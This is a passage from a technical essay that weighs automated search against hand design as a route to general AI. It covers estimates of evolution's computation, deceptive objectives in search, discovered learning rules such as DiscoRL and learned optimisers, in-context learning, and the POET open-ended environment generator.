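Clune argues that learning as much as possible is the only approach we know can work, because it already has. Natural selection is a very simple algorithm, and it went from the first replicators to the human mind. He concedes that it used an unfathomable amount of computation. Evolution's success therefore shows that the approach is possible, but not that anyone can afford the computing it would need.

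Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that if blind evolution could find intelligence, the problem cannot be terribly hard, so clever engineers should solve it soon. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun something like evolution. Only the second favours search, because if the problem is merely easier than it looks, that helps people who design AI by hand just as much.

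Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. But even if intelligence arose on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, every civilisation that wondered about its origins would live on a planet where it had arisen. A civilisation's own existence is therefore little evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers call this an observer-selection effect.

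How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist. After heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and after tails you had a 1% chance, so the probability of heads is $1/(1+0.01)$, or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That multiplies the odds of tails by 100, which cancels the earlier effect and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

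Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, because every observer finds that intelligence evolved. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. This could outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way.

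Readers who reject the Self-Indication Assumption need evidence undistorted by the selection effect. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence independently. This counts against the idea that evolving a crow's mind from early nervous systems required amazing luck. It doesn't show how much luck was needed to evolve the nervous system itself, which happened only once, or to get from there to human ability, which no other living species has reached.

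The timing of evolution provides a second check. If intelligence requires several very unlikely steps in a row, then on the planets where all of them happened in time, the steps tend to be spread out fairly evenly, and the time left after the last one is about as long as a typical gap between steps. Earth had perhaps a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which is consistent with a handful of such steps but not with hundreds. By one calculation that Shulman and Bostrom cite, if there were seven steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one step fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

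Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument gets strong support under the Self-Indication Assumption and perhaps moderate support under the Self-Sampling Assumption. That seems a fair reading. It leaves Clune with good evidence that a search can produce intelligence, but no evidence about how much computing the search would take.

### How much computation evolution used

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one simple piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. About $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, plus a tenfold allowance for other animals, come to $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP in a very simple model and more than a billion in a very detailed one, while cruder models that treat neurons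 in groups might need only one. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP per second, or roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP in total. However, their listed inputs multiply out to about $10^{34}$ FLOP per second at the low end, so $10^{31}$ either includes an unstated saving or is a mistake.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known later estimate in her 2020 report on when transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would become affordable. Her "evolution anchor" takes the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, performing $10^4$ FLOP per second, and assumes $10^{21}$ such animals alive at any time for $10^{16}$ seconds:

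$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{21} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

She treated this as a soft upper limit on what AI would need, reasoning that human methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it only 10% weight in her forecast.

In the 2023 project *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections and added their own estimate, based on the energy the Earth has received from the Sun.

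| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | All neurons over a billion years, in models from crude to detailed | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Cotra | All neurons over a billion years, with worm-like typical animals | $10^{41}$ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy from the Sun, converted at the efficiency of the human body or the brain | $2 \times 10^{40}$ or $6 \times 10^{40}$ |
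| Ege Erdil, energy | Energy from the Sun, converted at the best efficiency that physics allows | $10^{45}$ |
| Ege Erdil, luck | Cotra's figure, raised to allow for observer selection | $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$ |
| The blogger meanderingmoose | A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | $10^{60}$ |

Some of these figures are estimates of how much computing animals' brains did, while others are estimates of the computing needed to rerun evolution, including simulating the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere added between $5 \times 10^{27}$ and $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP or more for a simulated environment, which is negligible next to $10^{41}$, but a molecular simulation would take far more computing than everything else. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such detail, because an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning should work better than a copy of nature.

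Lin raises a more basic objection in *Biological Anchors External Review*, arguing that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that a computer can search efficiently and that contains one able to scale to general AI. If that is right, even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. Clune points out that a sufficiently flexible neural network can represent any learning algorithm or training environment, but admits that the resulting space may be too vast to search. Restricting the space makes the search feasible, but the restrictions are a form of hand design.

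*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, puts GPT-3's training in 2020 at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computation available for training has grown 3.6-fold a year, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans. Six years of growth at that rate would bring a training run in 2026 to about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Even if a full-size run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, evolution's $10^{41}$ FLOP would equal 200 trillion such runs.

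Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 26 years. But part of the growth comes from rising budgets and longer training runs, which cannot keep increasing at this pace for decades. At Shulman and Bostrom's rate for hardware improvement, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, closing the gap would take about 96 years. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, thought a computation on this scale would probably become affordable this century if models kept growing and becoming more efficient at the rates in Cotra's report.

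Nobody proposes to copy evolution exactly, so the estimates matter mainly as a baseline from which to subtract savings. Much of evolution's search went into immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Clune predicts that a well-designed search would save orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom agree that large savings are almost certainly possible, but say nobody knows whether they would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Fitting the search into one $5 \times 10^{26}$ run would take a saving of about 14. With a saving of 10, the search would still need about 10,000 such runs, while with 25 it would need a tiny fraction of one. The evolutionary estimate alone is therefore almost no help in judging whether search is practical today.

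### Deceptive objectives and stepping stones

Selecting directly for intelligence, which evolution never did, might reduce the computation needed, but Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work on search Clune builds on, argue that it can make a search fail. Clune repeats their example of someone who tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests. The bacteria all fail, so the breeder has no basis for choosing among them. The test becomes useful only once something about as clever as a child exists.

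Deception is worse, because following the score then leads the search away from the goal. For example, a robot in a maze might earn points for getting closer to the exit, when one corridor dead-ends at the exit wall and the real route begins by leading away from the exit. A search that keeps the highest scorers will fill the dead end with robots and discard every robot that set off along the real route.

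Clune thinks ambitious goals are usually reached through intermediate results that don't look like progress at the time. The microwave oven came out of radar research, which a manager who rewarded engineers for heating food a little faster each year would never have funded. Stanley and Lehman call such results stepping stones. Because their value often becomes clear only afterwards, a search that keeps only results that score well on the final goal will discard them.

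The remedy is to keep candidates because they are different. Lehman and Stanley's Novelty Search ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour, and it solved some problems that goal-driven search could not. Clune gives the example of a robot rewarded for reaching new places in a simulated San Francisco, which would have to learn to open doors, climb stairs and use lifts. Rewarding novelty alone tends to produce odd rather than skilled behaviour, so later algorithms keep the best performer of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. If the best performer in one category stops improving, a candidate that developed in another category can then replace it.

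The experimental support is mixed. Lehman and Stanley found that Novelty Search produced more compact networks, which suggested they would be easier to adapt. When Clune and colleagues tested this, the networks did not adapt to new tasks any faster.

The argument is weaker against today's pipeline than it was against the AI of 2019. Predicting the next token gives a useful signal from the start, since a model that knows only which words are common already beats random guessing. Each further improvement, from spelling to grammar to facts, also raises the score. Laboratories thus found an objective that is both broad and graded, while the example of the bacteria depends on there being none. The objective may still be deceptive further on, if the changes that most improve prediction lead away from some ability that matters.

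Clune also accepts that aiming at a target works when the learner is already close to it. This suggests that a search for a slightly better optimiser needs little open-endedness, because it has a clear score and a short distance to cover. A search for a successor to the transformer is much more prone to deception, because an early version of the successor would probably lose to a mature transformer on every benchmark. An archive could protect that early version, but each protected candidate requires more computation.

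### What a search costs

The cost of a search is roughly the number of candidates $N$ multiplied by the cost $c$ of one inner loop:

$$C = N \times c$$

Take a thousand candidates, which is a modest number given that the search over animal classifiers needed 2,500 trainings to improve a single rule. If every inner loop is a full-size run at the assumed 2026 figure of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, then

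$$C = 1{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{26} = 5 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

No laboratory could pay for that, because it would cost as much as a thousand frontier models.

If each candidate trains with a thousandth of the computation of a full-size run, an inner loop uses $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and the whole search uses as much computation as one full-size run. Training the winner at full size doubles the total. An ordinary run with the same budget would use twice the computation, so the search has to find a learner that is more than twice as efficient before the first model comes out ahead. Astral Codex Ten cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, so the search would need to find most of a typical year's progress on its own.

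The search is easier to justify if later models reuse the discovery. Suppose it finds only a 10% saving. A laboratory that trains one flagship model a year, each with 3.6 times the computation of the last, would save 10% of the first model's training computation in the first year, 36% in the second and about 130% in the third. By the third model, the search would have saved at least as much computation as it used. Clune similarly argues that the outer loop as a whole can be wasteful if it produces a learner that is very efficient from then on, as evolution did when it produced people.

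All of this assumes that results from small runs hold at full size. Performance in a small run is itself an objective, and it can be deceptive, as in the maze. The search will discard a learner whose advantage appears only after a great deal of training, because it will do worse than its rivals in every small run. Laboratories could test in stages, with a thousand candidates at a thousandth of full size, the best ten at a tenth, and the best one in full. Each stage uses as much computing as one full run, for a total of three. But the first stage would still eliminate a learner that improves late.

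Clune's remaining argument is that search will benefit over time, because outer loops can use more computation as it gets cheaper. If a laboratory's available computation grew fivefold a year, it would grow 1,000-fold in about 4.3 years, or 5.4 years at Epoch AI's 3.6-fold rate. By about 2031 or 2032, then, a thousand runs of the 2026 size would use as much computation as one frontier run of that time.

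But laboratories have so far put much of the growth in computation into pretraining larger models. If the inner loop grows as fast as the budget, a thousand full-size runs in 2031 will still need a thousand times the computation of one. A laboratory that spends only one frontier run's worth of computation on a thousand candidates will always be testing learners at the scale of the frontier four or five years earlier. Clune acknowledged that the shortage of computation favours the manual path, and said he would be much more confident in his own approach if vastly more became available overnight. Steady growth helps his approach much less, because laboratories on the manual path get the extra computation too.

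## Experiments on learning rules and architectures found by search

Video games are well suited to testing a search over learners, because game-playing agents need so little computation that an outer loop can evaluate hundreds of them as they train, which is impractical with frontier language models. In the strongest result of this kind, published in *Nature*, a Google DeepMind team used a search to find a reinforcement-learning rule, DiscoRL, that beat the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The experiment did not use a language model.

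### How DiscoRL finds a rule

A reinforcement-learning rule determines how an agent changes in response to experience. In the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers designed by hand in the 2010s, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each move, it adds the reward it just received to its estimate of the reward still to come, and shifts its old estimate towards this target. DiscoRL also shifts an agent's outputs towards targets, but a second neural network, the meta-network, produces them.

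Each agent looks at the game and outputs a probability for every action, $\pi$. It also outputs two lists of numbers, $y$ for the current situation and $z$ for each possible action, and nobody tells it what those numbers should mean. The meta-network then reads a short stretch of play from the last step back to the first, so that its target for an early move can depend on what happened afterwards. It sees the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended, and it produces the targets $\hat{\pi}$, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{z}$. In the simplified form given by *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, one reader's detailed summary of the *Nature* paper, the agent changes its weights $\theta$ to reduce

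$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, d(\pi_{\theta}, \hat{\pi}) + d(y_{\theta}, \hat{y}) + d(z_{\theta}, \hat{z}) + \ell_{\text{extra}} \,\right]$$

Here $d$ measures how far an output is from its target, and $\ell_{\text{extra}}$ covers a few conventional estimates that the designers kept. If an agent moves left and a large reward arrives three steps later, a good meta-network would set a target with a higher probability of moving left. At the start, though, the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are too.

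The outer loop improves the meta-network's weights, $\eta$, with a meta-gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}\cdot\frac{dJ}{d\theta}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the reward the agents collect. One factor measures how a small change in the rule would have changed the agent, and the other measures how that change in the agent would have affected its reward. For example, an agent might have a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0, a rule that adds $\eta$ to it at each of four updates, and a reward of $-(\theta-3)^2$, which is highest when the weight is 3. With $\eta = 0.5$ the weight ends at 2. Raising $\eta$ slightly moves the final weight four times as far, and at 2 the reward rises at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, so the meta-gradient is $4 \times 2 = 8$. Because this is positive, the outer loop raises $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.75$ the weight ends at 3.

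DiscoRL does this for a whole meta-network, averaging over many agents that play different games using the same rule. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small independent attempt to run the same procedure, each DiscoRL agent trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore had to work for new agents as well as experienced ones.

Finding a learning rule with meta-gradients takes much less compute than evolving one. An evolutionary search gets one score from each finished inner loop, while the meta-gradient gives a direction of change for every weight in the rule after a few updates. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each game.

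However, gradients are unreliable over long stretches of training. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) argues that this is because they compound across updates. If every update stretches a small difference by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold after 100 updates, and if every update shrinks it by 10%, almost nothing is left. DiscoRL differentiates through only a window of updates, so its outer loop doesn't directly account for effects that take a whole lifetime to appear. Despite this limit, the team needed several memory-saving techniques to make the calculation fit, even for game-playing agents.

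### What the discovered rules achieved

The team discovered one rule, Disco57, using the 57 Atari games. They discovered a second, Disco103, using those games plus two harder collections: ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional worlds. The baselines were MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a 2017 rule from OpenAI researchers that limits how much each update can change the agent.

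| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.86, above MuZero and other published hand-designed rules | About the same |
| ProcGen | Above published methods, including MuZero and PPO, without having met ProcGen before | Higher, but ProcGen was part of its discovery set |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | Higher |
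| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, which holds the record |

The Atari figure is an average over the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The comparison slightly favors Disco57 because the search found the rule on those same games, but people also spent years refining their own rules on Atari, so it is fairer than it looks. ProcGen is better evidence because the search did not use it. The NetHack result is impressive because the agent achieved it without the special subtasks and extra rewards that contestants often write for that game.

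Disco57 used 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours. At roughly 50 trillion operations per second per core, the larger search used at most about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP assumed earlier for a full-size training run in 2026. A frontier laboratory could easily afford to repeat the search many times. The benchmark scores don't account for this compute, which is reasonable if many later agents reuse the rule.

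The method's history suggests that much of the gain came from harder training tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced its forerunner, Learned Policy Gradient, in which the search also decided both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. But that search used very simple training tasks such as grid worlds, and although the resulting rule transferred to Atari, it performed well below the best hand-designed methods. The *Nature* team reports that its rule kept improving as they added more environments, greater variety and more experience. This is the most encouraging finding for anyone who hopes that outer loops will benefit from growing computation.

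People still designed much of DiscoRL, including the agent's architecture, the form of the update and the procedure for the outer loop. The strongest results also come from games with a fixed set of actions, so they are weak evidence about robots, for example, whose movements vary continuously.

### How the released rule fares in other hands

The team released Disco103, and outsiders have tested it on small tasks in recent preprints, with mixed results. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on two control tasks and four Atari games, using the console's memory instead of the screen image as input for the Atari games. The scores below are averages over five agents (higher is better, and Acrobot scores are always negative).

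| Task | DQN | Disco103 | Gaspard's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN, a much older algorithm, won four of the six. The scores vary a lot between agents, and the Seaquest gap is much smaller than that variation. The test conditions also differed greatly from those Disco103's designers used, which involved larger networks that saw images and trained for 200 million steps on each Atari game. Even so, the results suggest that Disco103 isn't a drop-in improvement on DQN for small problems.

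The last column comes from running the discovery procedure on sixteen randomly generated games, with about 150 times less experience than was used for Disco57. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games that Gaspard tried, but did worse than DQN on every human-designed one. This was a single run, so it confirms that the procedure works outside DeepMind but doesn't show how well it can do with modest resources.

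Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that one apparent advantage of the learned rule Disco103 came from the size of its store of past experience, not from the rule itself. Luo swapped the controls partway through training in Catch, a tiny game in which a paddle catches falling objects, and measured how well each agent recovered. Disco103 beat DQN by 0.516 on the summary score, but when both methods had equally large stores, DQN came out ahead by 0.090. Another of Luo's results favours learned rules. Disco103 keeps a memory of the agent's training so far, which helps it cope with rewards that range over a factor of a million. When Luo wiped that memory after each round of updates, the range shrank to a factor of a thousand.

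When two agents share an environment, which learning rule does better depends on the length of training and on the partner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed version of PPO for teams. In a navigation task, MAPPO led after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 led after about a million. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with and 2.99 with new partners, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with new partners. Luo and Li call their findings "laws", which is more than a few small simulated tasks can support, but the results suggest that a single score is a poor way to choose between learning rules.

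### Architecture search and the random baseline

The first large searches varied a network's layout. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others, rewarding it when a proposed design recognised images well. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. Its best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human-designed network.

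Later methods needed far less compute, but in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar asked whether their search algorithms helped at all. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, they picked designs at random from the same set of options and stopped the weak ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both benchmarks they tried. If random choice does as well as a search algorithm, the results are largely due to the people who chose the options. Many earlier papers had not tested for this with an equal-budget baseline.

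AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system from Google, gave its search far fewer ready-made parts. Each candidate was a short program built from basic mathematical operations, with one part to set up, one to predict and one to learn, and the evolutionary search started from empty programs. It rediscovered linear regression, and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. It also found known techniques, such as averaging a network's weights over training. On simple image tasks, the best program slightly beat a small hand-designed network. This is the closest anyone has come to Clune's hope of learning the learner from almost nothing, though the methods it found were roughly those already in textbooks.

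The work that followed was more practical and less open-ended. Researchers at Google, several of whom had worked on AutoML-Zero, used a similar evolutionary search over programs to find an optimiser called Lion. They started from optimisers that people had already written, but a single search still had to evaluate 30,000 candidates. Google reported using Lion in a production system for search advertising, which makes it one of the field's clearest practical successes.

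### Learned optimisers against moving targets

An optimiser looks like an ideal target for a search, because every training run needs one. The biggest attempt, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), replaced the optimiser's formula with a neural network. For each block of weights, a network with memory configures a tiny second network, which turns each gradient into a weight update. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months on tasks that ranged from simple image classifiers to transformers. The team claimed that it trained models four times as fast as a tuned version of Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, on half of their test tasks.

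*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, could not confirm VeLO's reported advantage. On an industry benchmark, VeLO was no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss and did not reliably find better solutions. Its developers had promised an optimiser with no settings to tune, but users must set the number of training steps in advance, and the evaluation found that this number needs tuning for each problem.

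Transfer has improved since. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes an optimiser that was meta-trained on four simple image tasks, using a network only 32 units wide, and then used to train language models of up to 1.3 billion weights. It beat a well-tuned AdamW, the long-standing default for language models, on every task. This weakens the worry that whatever a search finds in tiny runs will fail in larger ones. However, Muon, a newer optimiser than AdamW and also designed by people, reached a lower loss than the learned optimiser on the largest model.

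Even the score for such a search is hard to choose. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but when the small test models were pretrained on enough text, the ones pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning on mathematics. An outer loop that ranked optimisers by pretraining loss would have picked Muon every time. This is a real example of the deceptive objectives that Stanley and Lehman warn about.

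Hand-designed methods also remain standard for practical reasons. A formula with three or four settings is easy to adjust when an expensive run goes wrong, while nobody can read off why a learned network makes a given update. Researchers can also extract the useful idea from a search. One team learned a replacement for part of PPO, studied what the network was doing, and wrote a simple formula that imitated it. People who use that formula are using a hand-written rule, though the search contributed to it.

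### Which kind of search works best

Most papers compare a discovered rule with a hand-designed one, and few compare search methods. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways to learn each of several replaceable parts of reinforcement learning, including the optimiser and the term that stops an agent changing too fast. One method is black-box learning, in which evolution or gradients adjust a neural network. Another has a language model propose code and learn from the measured scores. The paper also tests copying a finished black-box rule into a new network or a readable formula.

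Language-model proposals needed only tens of evaluations and often worked best on unfamiliar tasks, partly because the model changed its starting rule so little. In one test, it started from Adam and its best optimiser was nearly identical. It failed badly when the rule had to combine about 20 unfamiliar inputs, and it couldn't be used on Learned Policy Gradient because there was no suitable hand-written rule to start from. Black-box learning needed a lot of compute, produced unreadable rules and sometimes fitted its training tasks too closely. But it was the only method that could handle many inputs and long training, and Goldie and colleagues rate it the most scalable. Copying a black-box rule into a network of the same size sometimes made it generalise better without needing more experience, while copying it into a formula rarely helped.

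A serious weakness of the study, which its authors acknowledge, is that they learned each rule only once because of the high cost, so luck may explain some of the differences. The language model was o3-mini, which is old by 2026 standards, and the result on 20 inputs might well be different with a current model.

### From games to language models

No frontier laboratory has published an account of training a language model with a rule like DiscoRL. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO, both designed by people, as the main methods for post-training. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely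 with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

*Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026) used evolution to search for a better measure of that drift in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each candidate measure was a network with 380 adjustable numbers. The search tested twelve candidates in each of fifteen rounds, which took 180 training runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three repeats.

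| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with its usual penalty (Dr. GRPO version) | 81.2 | 59.8 |
| Hand-written alternative penalty | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| Network penalty, random starting point | 85.1 | 60.1 |
| Network penalty, evolved starting point | 85.5 | 60.8 |

Replacing the usual penalty clearly helped in mathematics, but evolution improved on a random start by less than a point, and a one-line formula did better than the evolved version. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the evolved version solved 60.7% and ordinary GRPO solved 62.1%. Yuan and colleagues say the search may not be worth the expense. It was very small, with twelve candidates for 380 numbers, so it is weak evidence about what a search with DeepMind's resources could do.

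Experiments on games and small models can therefore show that automatic search can find a better learning rule than experts have written, but not that the gain would carry over to a language model. DiscoRL found such a rule, which reportedly still worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in the discovery runs. In a game, the score is exact and an agent can start again millions of times. A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, so a better rule for the last stage has less left to improve, and programs can check only some of the model's work. The cheapest informative test would be to discover a rule on models of about a billion weights, then use it to train a model perhaps a hundred times larger and compare the result with that of an equally tuned GRPO. A win for the learned rule would be much stronger evidence for a frontier route than any Atari score.

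Some products of search have nevertheless reached large language models. In 2017 Google researchers ran an automated search over activation functions, the simple mathematical functions a network can apply at each unit, and called the best one they found Swish. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama both use SwiGLU, a layer that Noam Shazeer built by hand around Swish. The discovery is a little less impressive because others had already proposed the same function under another name. Another Google search, for a more efficient transformer, led to squaring the output of a common activation function, as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B does. These parts are useful, but their effects are modest, and removing them would not set a model back by anything like a generation. They support the claim that search supplies components, but they fall well short of the threshold for a frontier route.

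### Ordinary training as the outer loop

Perhaps pretraining already performs this search, though nobody designed it to. Each document in a pretraining set is a little like a separate task. A model that works out from the first page who the characters are, or what notation the author uses, will predict the second page better, so training rewards the ability to learn while reading. In the two-loop formula, the model's weights correspond to $\varphi$, and its internal activity while it reads corresponds to $\theta_i$.

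*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest experimental evidence that a transformer can contain a good learning algorithm that nobody wrote. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, using a new random linear function for each sequence. Given examples from a function it had never seen, a trained transformer predicted the next output about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, without any change to its weights. But the researchers had supplied a stream of separate learning tasks, which is effectively a meta-learning set-up.

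Chan, Santoro and colleagues came closer to ordinary data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained networks on sequences of labelled characters and varied the statistics of the sequences. Transformers learned from context when the data resembled language in having many rare items that tend to cluster when they occur. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not. This supports the idea that training on plain text teaches models to learn, and that the transformer architecture, which people designed, also contributes.

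The best-known evidence against learning from examples in the prompt came the same year, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave twelve language models, including GPT-3, worked examples with randomly chosen answers. Performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell, so the models were probably using the examples to recognise tasks they already knew, and learning little from them. A year later, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, for instance by marking every favourable review as negative. Small models ignored the reversal, while larger ones followed it, even though it contradicted their training. This is a better test, because reversed labels contain a rule to learn and random labels don't. The result suggests that real learning from examples grows with scale, as we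 would expect if ordinary training acts as an outer loop.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence against that view. When small networks kept training after in-context learning had appeared, the ability often faded as they came to store the answers in their weights, even though the training loss kept falling. Ordinary training rewards a correct prediction whether the model worked out the answer from the context or remembered it. An explicit outer loop that tests learners on new tasks would penalise the loss of in-context learning.

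What a model learns in context is also lost when the context ends. A lasting change requires updating the weights, which is still done with rules like GRPO. In-context learning does not compete with learned update rules for that purpose, and a better learned rule would be just as valuable to a model that already learns well from its prompt. Elsewhere the implicit route is much cheaper, because the learning ability comes from a training run that the laboratory was going to pay for anyway.

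Both routes also depend on the training tasks. DiscoRL improved when it was trained on harder and more varied games, and Chan and colleagues could switch in-context learning on or off by changing the statistics of the training data. DeepMind's AdA combines the two routes. Researchers deliberately trained it on a vast range of generated tasks, and it adapts to new ones through its memory, with its weights fixed. The choice of training tasks may therefore have more influence on how well a system learns than the design of its learning rule.

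## Experiments on automatically generated tasks and environments

Clune thought that automatically generating tasks for a learner would be harder than automating the design of its learning rule. He asked how to reward a program that designs environments. One option is to score it by how well learners then do on a chosen target. He and colleagues tried this with Generative Teaching Networks, in which one network produces training data for a second, and an outer loop adjusts the first according to how well the second then recognises handwritten digits. Clune thought a target helps only a learner that is already close to it, so for reaching general AI he preferred an open-ended program that invents its own challenges. He expected general AI to appear eventually among the solutions to those challenges.

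### POET

Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2019) built a small version of such a program in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Simulated two-legged robots learn to cross obstacle courses, each defined by a few numbers that set the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and steps, and the roughness of its ground. A robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

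A run starts with one flat course and one untrained robot. POET then repeats three operations:

1. It copies a course whose robot already scores at least 200 and changes some of the numbers at random, for example by making the stumps 0.2 units higher. It keeps the new course only if the robot that will start there scores between 50 and 300, which rules out hopeless and trivial courses, and it favours courses unlike the earlier ones.
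2. It trains every robot on its own course, all at the same time.
3. Every so often it tries the robots on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Up to 20 courses are active at once, and the oldest makes way when a new one arrives.

The third operation, moving robots between courses, matters most. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, POET put a copy of it on a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing robot back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349, while the kneeling robot reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. When the kneeling robot trained alone for 3,000 iterations, it never stood up. The stumps were a stepping stone to better walking on flat ground, though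 few people would have thought to use them for that.

Wang and colleagues trained new robots directly on three courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same training algorithm and five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The robots had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still. The team also trained robots on sequences of gradually harder courses leading to each target, which often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the harder ones. Without transfer, POET itself solved none of the hardest courses, where the gaps were at least twice as wide and the ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in the standard version of the test.

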